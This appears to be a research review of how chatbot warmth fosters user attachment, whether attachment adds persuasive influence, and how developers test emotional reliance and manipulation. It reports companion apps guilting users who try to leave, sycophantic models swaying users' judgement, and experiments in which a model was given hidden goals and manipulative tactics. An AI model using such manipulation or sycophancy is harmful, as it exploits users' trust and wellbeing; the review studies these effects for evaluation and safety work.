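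Using a relationship-seeking version for a month also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, compared with using a distant version. A single session had no significant effect on this likelihood a month later.

### Fading enjoyment and growing sadness

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this by comparing how engaging and likeable people found the model with how sad they were when conversations ended.

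People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions than to the distant ones and, averaged over the month, rated them 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable. But ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

Between the first conversation and the twentieth, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement over the distant versions shrank from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation and those of the distant versions rose by 0.19, so people both tired of the former and came to like the latter more. Over 19 steps, these changes add up to 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.8 points, almost all of the 7-point drop.

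Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with stronger relationship-seeking. Most of that rise came in the final week, which makes it hard to interpret. The first three Fridays were followed by only a weekend's break, but after the fourth, participants lost the model altogether. They may have reported more sadness because the loss was bigger, even if their attachment had not grown.

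Sadness at parting grew over the weeks, but perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Saying that attachment grew while liking faded is therefore too simple.

The researchers also fitted trends to each person's ratings and sorted people by whether their liking and sadness were rising or falling.

| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
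| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% whose sadness rose as their liking fell as showing signals of "dependency formation". To compare the settings, they calculated how many people would have to use a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one for one more person to show this pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with relationship-seeking AI − risk with distant AI) = 23.

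The difference in risk is therefore 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking versions and 21% with distant ones. The number needed to harm fell to 11 when relationship-seeking AI with personal topics was compared with distant AI with policy topics.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification is based on the direction of the trends, not their size, so someone who enjoyed the conversations slightly less and felt a little sadder in the last week could be grouped with someone in real difficulty. The difference between the settings is still informative, because the same classification applied to everyone.

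Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable health benefit over the month compared with distant AI. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) for emotional health, mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) for social health, mainly loneliness and social contact. These intervals rule out all but a very small average benefit or harm, though some individuals may have gained while others lost. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

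### Why attachment peaked at a moderate setting

Attachment, engagement, seeing the AI as a friend and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate strength of +0.5. Replies were still coherent at +1, so garbled text doesn't explain the drop there. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A model that displays too much emotion or claims to have lived a human life may put people off in a similar way.

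A simple invented curve shows why such a peak matters. Suppose that sadness at parting, S, depends on the strength of the steering vector, λ, like this:

S = 45 + 4λ − 4λ².

| Strength (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness (S) | 37 | 42 | 45 | 46 | 45 |

The two warm settings average 45.5 and the two distant ones 39.5, a gap of 6 points, as in the trial. But almost all of the increase comes from making a cold model less cold. The slope of the curve is 4 − 8λ, so attachment peaks at λ = 0.5 and falls as the model becomes more relationship-seeking. The researchers' curves have an extra term, which makes their shape less regular, but they also rise and then fall.

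Suppose a more capable model can produce far more relationship-seeking behaviour than a weaker one, by inventing a richer personal history, expressing affection in more ways and never running out of questions about the user's day. If the weaker model can already reach the level at which attachment peaks, the extra range won't elicit more attachment. A developer needs a model that can reach that level and a way to find it. Kirk and colleagues found it by trying five settings on an open model from 2024.

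However, a more capable model might make people more attached at every setting, by expressing the same amount of affection with better timing or making its concern more believable. The curve's peak is also an average over many people. One person may want a devoted companion and another a polite assistant, so a model that could work out what each user wanted might elicit more attachment than any fixed setting.

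The trial can't test these possibilities because it used only one model, which Kirk and colleagues describe as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems. Their results count against the idea that more relationship-seeking always produces more attachment, but they don't show whether a more capable model would produce more attachment at the same level of relationship-seeking.

### Topics, memory and other product choices

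The topic of conversation also mattered. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to debate policy, more than three times the effect of the model's manner. They also scored 6.7 points higher on self-disclosure and 3.5 points higher on perceived understanding.

The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in self-disclosure more than doubled. Some of the gap in reliance may have little to do with attachment, because career advice gives people more to act on than an argument about taxes. But that was equally true every week, so it wouldn't explain why the gap grew. An app that invites people to discuss their relationships may therefore elicit more attachment than one that doesn't, even if both use the same model.

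Memory had little effect on attachment, although participants noticed it. They rated the model's memory of past conversations at 83.6 when it had summaries and 33.0 when it didn't. Memory made no difference to how much they liked the model, and it moved their view of the AI from tool towards friend by only 3.0 points, compared with 14.5 for a relationship-seeking manner. Among people whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated its memory about 13 points higher. Warmth may give people some of the feeling of being known, even when the model has no memory of their past conversations.

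A month of short conversations doesn't give a model much to remember, though. Memory could matter more after a year, and losing it could hurt users even if memory did little to make them attached. The people who mourned GPT-4o had often shared far more with it than anyone could in this trial.

Companion apps also have features designed to bring people back. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes apps that unlock new abilities through frequent use and chatbots that seem to need a daily visit. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative tactics when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty. A scripted message could do this without a capable model. But the audit recorded what the apps did, and such messages may irritate people more often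 than they deepen a bond.

### What heavy ChatGPT users have in common

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied attachment among ChatGPT users in two ways. For the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as affection, pet names and requests for support. It compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

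Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But in the top tenth of users for each cue, the cue appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. All of these conversations used the same voice mode, so differences in general capability are unlikely to explain such a wide spread.

This concentration also affects how to read the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If, for example, one person in 100 forms an intense bond with a chatbot, a group of 400 will contain about four such people. Their responses will hardly move the group's average, however strong their bonds are.

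Early evidence that voice matters came from a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, in which most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. But people who want an emotional conversation may be more likely to choose voice.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested this by randomly assigning people to use GPT-4o by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. It asked participants to use the model for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial.

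Emotional cues were more common in text than in voice, and people using text also disclosed more about themselves. After adjusting for time spent, emotional dependence was lower with voice than with text, by 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging voice on a scale from 1 to 5. The earlier pattern therefore probably came from differences in who chose voice. However, adjusting for time may remove part of voice's real effect, because voice itself led people to talk for longer. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

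People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month more emotionally dependent on it. They were also lonelier and socialised less. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they examined. But the researchers didn't assign people to use the chatbot more or less, so attachment may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. People who socialised less at the start did use it more, but only slightly (the correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation). The amount of use is also a poor guide to its purpose. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use may be enjoying it casually, seeking occasional reassurance or relying on it as a central way to manage their emotions.

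How attached people became depended a lot on the person. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, someone who scored one point higher on emotional dependence after the first week scored 0.76 points higher at the end of the month, other things being equal. Past users of companion chatbots became more dependent, as did people who trusted the AI more. People who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. These correlations are exploratory, and the trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so that score may include some early effect of the chatbot.

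The engaging voice did not make people more dependent than the neutral one, which seems to conflict with the results from Kirk and colleagues. Differences in study design could explain the conflict. Fang and colleagues set the chatbot's manner with a prompt, had only about 109 people in each of nine conditions, and used a questionnaire on which most people scored near the minimum. Fewer than two-fifths of the people they recruited finished the study. Kirk and colleagues' steering trial was larger, had few dropouts and covered a wider range of manner, so it is better evidence that warmth can increase attachment. But it tested only text, and the ChatGPT results suggest that sounding more human doesn't always make people more dependent.

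### Are these bonds really attachment?

Some psychologists doubt that research like this shows attachment. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

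The objection uses a stricter definition of attachment than the one used so far. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, feels secure enough to explore the world because of it, and suffers when separated from it. Being fond of a chatbot or using it every day doesn't meet this definition. Nor is it enough for addiction, which requires signs such as losing control over use, neglecting other parts of life, or continuing despite harm.

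Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School takes the opposite view. According to the HBS AI Institute, he argues that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment. Some of the evidence comes from 14 Replika users who made the chatbot part of their lunch breaks or bedtime routines. He also notes that Replika users report feeling close to it, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. This supports the view that some companion-app users are attached in a fairly full sense. It doesn't show the same for typical ChatGPT users, and feeling close to a chatbot doesn't show that it helps anyone explore the world.

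Strong bonds also formed with much older models. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* summarises interviews with 25 Replika users in Norway, whose companions ran on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Updates and technical faults led users to grieve the lost bond. If such grief counts as attachment in the strict sense, attachment doesn't require a model nearly as capable as those of 2026.

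The trial by Kirk and colleagues covers only part of attachment as strictly defined. Sadness at parting and the goodbye choice relate to separation, and wishing to talk between sessions relates to closeness. But the conversations were scheduled, so the trial couldn't show whether people would turn to the model when they were upset. It also didn't measure whether the model made people feel secure enough to try new things.

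The case for addiction is weaker. Sessions of 5 to 10 minutes a day gave participants little chance to lose control. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, problematic use after the first week averaged 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' distress after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, but accepts that it may not be clinically diagnosable. The comparison is weak evidence of addiction, because people also grieve for friends and pets without being addicted to them.

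Estimates of dependence also vary widely between studies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, whereas the average participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues scored near the bottom of the scale. The studies used different questionnaires and sampled different kinds of users, so neither figure reliably estimates dependence among chatbot users in general.

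The reviews also have weaknesses. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate, but Yan made all the ratings alone and didn't keep complete search records. Impram and Szabo's team had also lost its original search records, according to Dolan, and its 12 studies are not an exhaustive set.

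The objection doesn't affect the main results of the steering trial, because they don't depend on what the bond is called. The trial assigned people at random, and a relationship-seeking manner made them sadder at parting, more likely to feel understood and more interested in AI companionship than a distant manner did. The objection also doesn't affect the findings of a peak at a moderate setting and fading enjoyment. All these results concern attachment as a felt bond, which is less than attachment theory would require.

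The evidence does not support calling 23% of participants dependent, or treating the one extra case per 23 people as a count of people harmed. The link between heavy use and dependence is only a correlation.

Capability could also matter more under the stricter definition. A fairly modest model can make people a little sad to say goodbye after four weeks, but a model may need to be much more capable to give someone a sense of security through years of changing circumstances.

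## Does attachment give a model influence that persuasion experiments miss?

Most persuasion experiments measure one short conversation with an unfamiliar AI that argues a set position. Such experiments so far suggest that a friendly manner adds little to persuasion, but they can't show whether people who have become attached to a model over weeks or months are easier to influence. If so, a small model that people love could sway them more than a larger one with better arguments.

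### The argument and its source

Psychologists often explain persuasion with the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two routes to a changed attitude. On the central route, people think carefully about the argument, and the change tends to last. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as whether they like the person making the argument, and the change tends to fade. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade* that trust can play a part in both.

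The best evidence that the argument itself persuades people comes from the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the number of factual claims closely predicted persuasion. But when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of one conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

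*Listen for a change?* tested whether liking a human persuader makes their message more persuasive, using a field experiment. Professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people in the United States. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change was still present five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but didn't make the story more persuasive.

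This result is evidence against the idea that rapport is a quick way to persuade people, but ten minutes with a good listener is very different from a long relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, where the persuaders were strangers to the participants. They note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective.

### A month of use and beliefs about AI consciousness

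In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of the model made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, although the researchers hadn't told the model to argue for this. At the end, participants answered questions about whether AI is really conscious, has emotions, is aware of itself, and feels pleasure and pain. People who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 4.93 points higher than those who had used distant versions, though most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious. The difference in how conscious AI seemed to them was larger, at 11.01 points.

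In the separate single-conversation study, the difference in belief was 0.88 points, which could easily be due to chance. Judging from the published significance levels, the two studies' effects probably differ. But participants in the single-conversation study answered a month after talking to the model, so an early effect may have faded.

A bigger problem is that the relationship-seeking versions simulated emotions and claimed lived experience, so over a month participants read many statements that bore directly on whether AI is conscious. Those statements could have convinced someone who felt no bond. The result shows that repeated conversations can change a belief that a single conversation may not change, but it doesn't show that attachment caused the change. Measuring a belief unrelated to AI, such as an opinion on housing policy, would be a cleaner test.

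### Sycophancy is influential, but a warm tone may not be

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects people's judgement of their own conflicts. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

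| Experiment | Participants | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Sycophancy clearly influenced people, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on either judgement. The experiment could have missed a tone effect of about 0.3 points, but not one nearly as large as the effect of sycophancy. People also trusted a reply more when it was labelled as human, but it didn't influence them more. Both results suggest that a reply's content mattered much more than how people felt about its source.

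The sycophancy results don't show that people follow a model because they like it, since an endorsement is itself an argument that the person did nothing wrong. The experiments also compared endorsement with criticism, not with a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. Agreeing with someone is also much easier than persuading them of something they don't want to hear.

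Yazan and colleagues tested a less welcome kind of influence by having an assistant argue against expert advice. They asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a risk budget for its flood barriers. Participants first read experts' reasons for the budget, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it explained its points using the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

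Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Tailored explanations alone had a similar effect. The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature had a detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

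Warmth in this experiment meant greetings, praise and emojis, which could easily look unprofessional in a discussion of flood risk. The added warmth also didn't increase trust, perhaps because participants already found the neutral assistant fairly warm. So the experiment is good evidence that cheerful wording doesn't automatically persuade, but we can't learn much from it about a model that has earned someone's trust.

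People may also misjudge how much a sympathetic tone persuades. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models answer posts on a Reddit forum where users mark comments that changed their minds. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the user, often with phrases like the one in the title. Trust was among the rarest qualities in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. Raters still judged the AI replies more likely to change the user's view in 83% of comparisons, but the study didn't measure whether the replies did so.

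### Following advice over several days

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 participants discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day, participants felt closer to the chatbot (by 0.15 points) and reported taking its advice more (by 0.08 points), which adds up to increases of about 0.6 and 0.3 points between the first day and the fifth.

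Growing closeness may have made people more receptive to the advice. But ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose at almost the same rate as closeness, so people may just have found its advice good. The researchers didn't vary the chatbot's warmth, and their analysis doesn't test whether feeling closer led people to take more advice. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an experiment by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. People evidently don't need a long relationship with an AI to act on its personal advice.

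The chatbot may have gained influence less directly. After five days, participants in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If a chatbot replaces people who might disagree with it, its influence could grow without any single message becoming more persuasive. However, comfort with asking friends and experts didn't fall in the third group, whose chatbot had background information from a survey. Every group used a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the conversations caused.

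### Changing minds and prompting action

Experiments that measure only opinions could miss influence on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models talk to UK adults about one of eight real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

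Supplying information about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a combination of all the strategies. Across 15 conditions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing was 0.05, though with so few conditions the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

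The models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased petition signing mainly among people who did. A companion could likewise have more effect by encouraging people to act on what they already believe than by changing their beliefs. The experiments didn't test this, because they didn't vary warmth or attachment, and signing a petition is a small commitment compared with leaving a job or a partner.

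### Do persuasion experiments understate the risk?

Attachment could increase a model's influence by making each argument more convincing, or by bringing people back for more conversations. The evidence for the first effect is weak. Attentive listening, a warm tone and greater trust in the source did not increase influence in experiments that measured them separately from content. Akbulut and colleagues also cite research in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. These findings support the view that influence depends mostly on content, at least between strangers.

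The case for repeated contact is stronger, because it doesn't require attached people to be more gullible. Suppose that one conversation a week moves someone's opinion by 2 points, and that 80% of any accumulated change survives until the next week. An experiment with a single conversation would find an effect of 2 points. With weekly conversations, the total would eventually approach

2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points.

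The real build-up could be much smaller, since people may tire of hearing the same case. But Hackenburg and colleagues argue that outside paid studies, exposure may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. People who are attached to a model seek that exposure. Sycophancy may also increase exposure, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were about 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic model.

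Single-conversation experiments therefore probably understate the influence of models that people use every day, as long as those models push consistently in one direction. It is still an open question whether attachment also makes each argument more persuasive.

### An experiment that could decide

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has the closest existing design. It randomly assigned Italian adults to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large for four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. The final dataset covers 770 people.

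That design can compare models over time, but it didn't vary warmth, and the four models were all fairly capable. Asking people how much they have changed their minds is also less reliable than measuring their opinions before and after. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so those who stayed may have been unusually receptive.

A better experiment would vary capability and warmth independently. Researchers could take a weak and a strong model with the same post-training and make a warm and a neutral version of each. For four weeks, participants would talk to one of the four versions about everyday matters, and the model wouldn't try to persuade them of anything. The researchers would measure attachment, then have an AI argue for a position on a new issue. Half of the participants would hear the argument from the model they knew, and the other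 half from an unfamiliar copy with the same capability and manner but a different name and no shared history. A control group would instead have a conversation unrelated to the issue.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Warm models persuade better only when participants know them | Attachment adds influence beyond the argument |
| The stronger model persuades better, regardless of warmth or familiarity | Content does most of the work |
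| Familiar warmth helps the weak and strong models equally | Influence through attachment doesn't depend on capability |
| Familiar warmth helps the strong model more | Capability makes attachment more influential |

Everyone would need to have the same number of conversations, or researchers couldn't tell stronger persuasion from more exposure. Another group could choose how often to talk, which would show how much influence attachment adds by bringing people back. Researchers should measure opinions again months later, along with an action such as signing a petition.

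Such an experiment would need many participants. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting views, detecting a 3-point difference between warm and neutral models with 80% power would take about 1,400 people, not counting the control group. Testing whether that difference is 3 points larger for familiar models than for unfamiliar ones would take about 5,600, because it compares two differences. Comparing that extra effect between the weak and strong models would take about 22,000. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants, so researchers would probably need to have each person discuss several issues.

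The researchers would also have to keep the arguments the same. Making a model warmer can make it more sycophantic, and a model that gives in whenever a participant objects would be a poor test of whether attachment persuades. Yazan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving every version of their assistant the same counterarguments.

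## How should evaluations test the ability to elicit attachment?

Before releasing a model, developers need to test directly how attached people will become to it, because benchmark scores won't show this. The closest published tests each cover part of the problem. OpenAI checks whether its models' replies encourage emotional reliance, but it doesn't measure how attached people become. Google DeepMind measures effects on people, but its studies are about manipulation in a single sitting.

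### What a good test would need

Developers should test every version of a model they release, and retest whenever they change its post-training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from seven weeks later. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Accuracy on a test of factual recall went from 46% to 44%, so anyone watching only that score would have missed the change.

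A test also has to last long enough for a bond to form. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the relationship-seeking versions' early lead in engagement shrank by more than half, so a single-session test would have overestimated their long-term appeal.

Evaluations should measure how attached people become. A test that scored only relationship-seeking behaviour would have rated the most intense version in that trial as the riskiest, although people became more attached to a milder one.

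Finally, developers should measure how much attachment a model elicits by default separately from the most it could elicit. The default affects people who use an ordinary chatbot, and the upper limit matters because other companies can prompt or fine-tune the same model to act as a companion.

OpenAI already makes this distinction for other risks. For the August 2026 update described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), it ran safety tests, including the one for emotional reliance, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those. It ran tests of dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper limit. For some biology tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, it used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The equivalent for attachment would be a copy of the model prompted or fine-tuned to be as devoted a companion as possible.

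### OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests

OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance covers replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The original test used conversations chosen because existing models hadn't handled them well, and a language model graded the replies. By the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI had made emotional reliance part of its pre-launch safety review.

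OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer version of the test, in which simulated users respond to the model and try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. The score is the share of replies that comply with the policy. The table combines results from the July and August 2026 reports, but scores can be compared only within the same report.

| July report | Replies that complied | August report | Replies that complied |
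|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 85.7% | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.3% | GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.7% | | |

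The scores don't rise steadily with capability. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4, and the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than the cheaper Terra and Luna. The August version of Sol scored 15.6 points higher than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, but about the same on emotional reliance. The tables have no margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

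Even a small difference could matter in a long conversation, though. If each reply independently had a 1.1% chance of breaking the policy, as the June update's score implies, 20% of conversations with 20 replies would contain a violation. For the August version of Sol, at 3.9%, the figure would be 55%. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI's simulated users are also much more demanding than ordinary ones, so neither figure estimates the rate in normal use.

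Later models seem to have held steady or improved. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Luna did not differ significantly from their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the simulated conversations. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18, after OpenAI added protections for teenagers to its post-training.

The test's main limitation is that it measures compliance with a policy rather than how much attachment the model elicits. The company's rule is that models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". A funny, attentive model could follow that rule in every reply, and people would still grieve to lose it. The test also doesn't measure how much attachment the model could elicit if an operator asked it to be a companion.

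### Evidence from real conversations

OpenAI can compare its simulated conversations with live use, and the results sometimes differ. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced on the simulated self-harm conversations. But when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The simulations may exaggerate problems that seldom arise, or the live experiment may have missed rare ones. OpenAI said it would investigate.

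OpenAI has also used a method that falls between simulation and live use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and classified the results automatically. It forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies, and the estimated rates of disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

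This approach would be a quick way to check emotional reliance in realistic conversations. But it replaces only one reply, and everything the user wrote was a response to the old model, so it can't show whether the user would have confided more or come back more often if they had been talking to the new model from the start.

Evaluations can also use live data to look for signs of attachment in users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Tracking this figure after each update would come closer to measuring attachment than grading replies does, but it would miss attached users who don't show it in their messages.

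### DeepMind's manipulation studies

Other published tests cover related risks. Anthropic published a persuasion study with human participants in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute contributed tests of alignment, monitoring and safeguards to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report. Google DeepMind has done the most to separate what a model does from its effect on people.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. For the first group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. For the second, they gave it the same kind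 of goal but specified no tactics and told it not to deceive. The third group, the control, read one-sided information cards.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They then had chances to act on it. In the policy study, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
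|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and instructions to manipulate helped | Without those instructions, AI did worse than the cards |
| Changed sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | AI beat the cards only with instructions to manipulate |
| Agreed to a petition or expert advice | Both beat the cards | None | None |
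| Gave up or staked money | None | Both beat the cards | None |

An automated judge also checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The model used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% otherwise, but the two conditions didn't differ significantly on any policy outcome.

Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to judge the model's success. The tactics may add little to ordinary arguments, which would fit the evidence that much of the persuasion comes from facts. The researchers didn't count tactics in the finance and health conversations, where instructions to manipulate sometimes did help, so the number of tactics and the model's success could be more closely related there. King (2026) also says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that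 some tactics may be more likely than others to cause harmful outcomes.

Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. Tests of attachment should therefore not rely on a single national sample, especially since Japanese and English speakers reacted so differently to the loss of GPT-4o.

DeepMind has released its materials so that others can repeat the studies. The design would need major changes to measure attachment, because each participant had only one conversation. The studies also tested only one model, so they do not show whether more capable models manipulate better.

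### Persuasion tests that disagree

An automated test may rank models consistently and still mislead, because another test of supposedly the same ability would rank them differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues found this when they ran nine persuasion tests on the same 15 models. Seven of the models came first on at least one test. The table shows how closely each test's ranking matched the average ranking from the other eight.

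| What the model had to do | Type | Rank correlation with the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Justify choosing one argument over another | Persuasion | 0.85 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Persuasion | 0.61 |
| Win support for a subjective claim | Persuasion | 0.59 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | Persuasion | 0.54 |
| Get another model to say a codeword unawares | Manipulation | 0.52 |
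| Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | Persuasion | 0.40 |
| Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | Manipulation | 0.39 |
| Con another model into giving money | Manipulation | 0.18 |
| Convince another model of a false claim | Manipulation | −0.37 |

The wrong-answer debate gave unreliable results, so the researchers left it out of most of their analysis. Among the other eight tests, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was only 0.25. Random error can lower the correlation between two tests, and the standard correction is to divide that correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities. The corrected average was 0.29, so random error explains little of the disagreement.

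The tests' results were consistent mainly in showing that the smallest models were poor persuaders. Among the five models accessed through their developers, which included the most capable ones, the average correlation was 0.00. Five models give only a rough estimate, but a reliable ranking matters most for these models.

Refusals partly explain the low average correlation, which rose from 0.25 to 0.34 when refused attempts were left out. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ranked in the top two on four of the five ordinary persuasion tests but in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. It refused to play the codeword game at all, which counted as failure.

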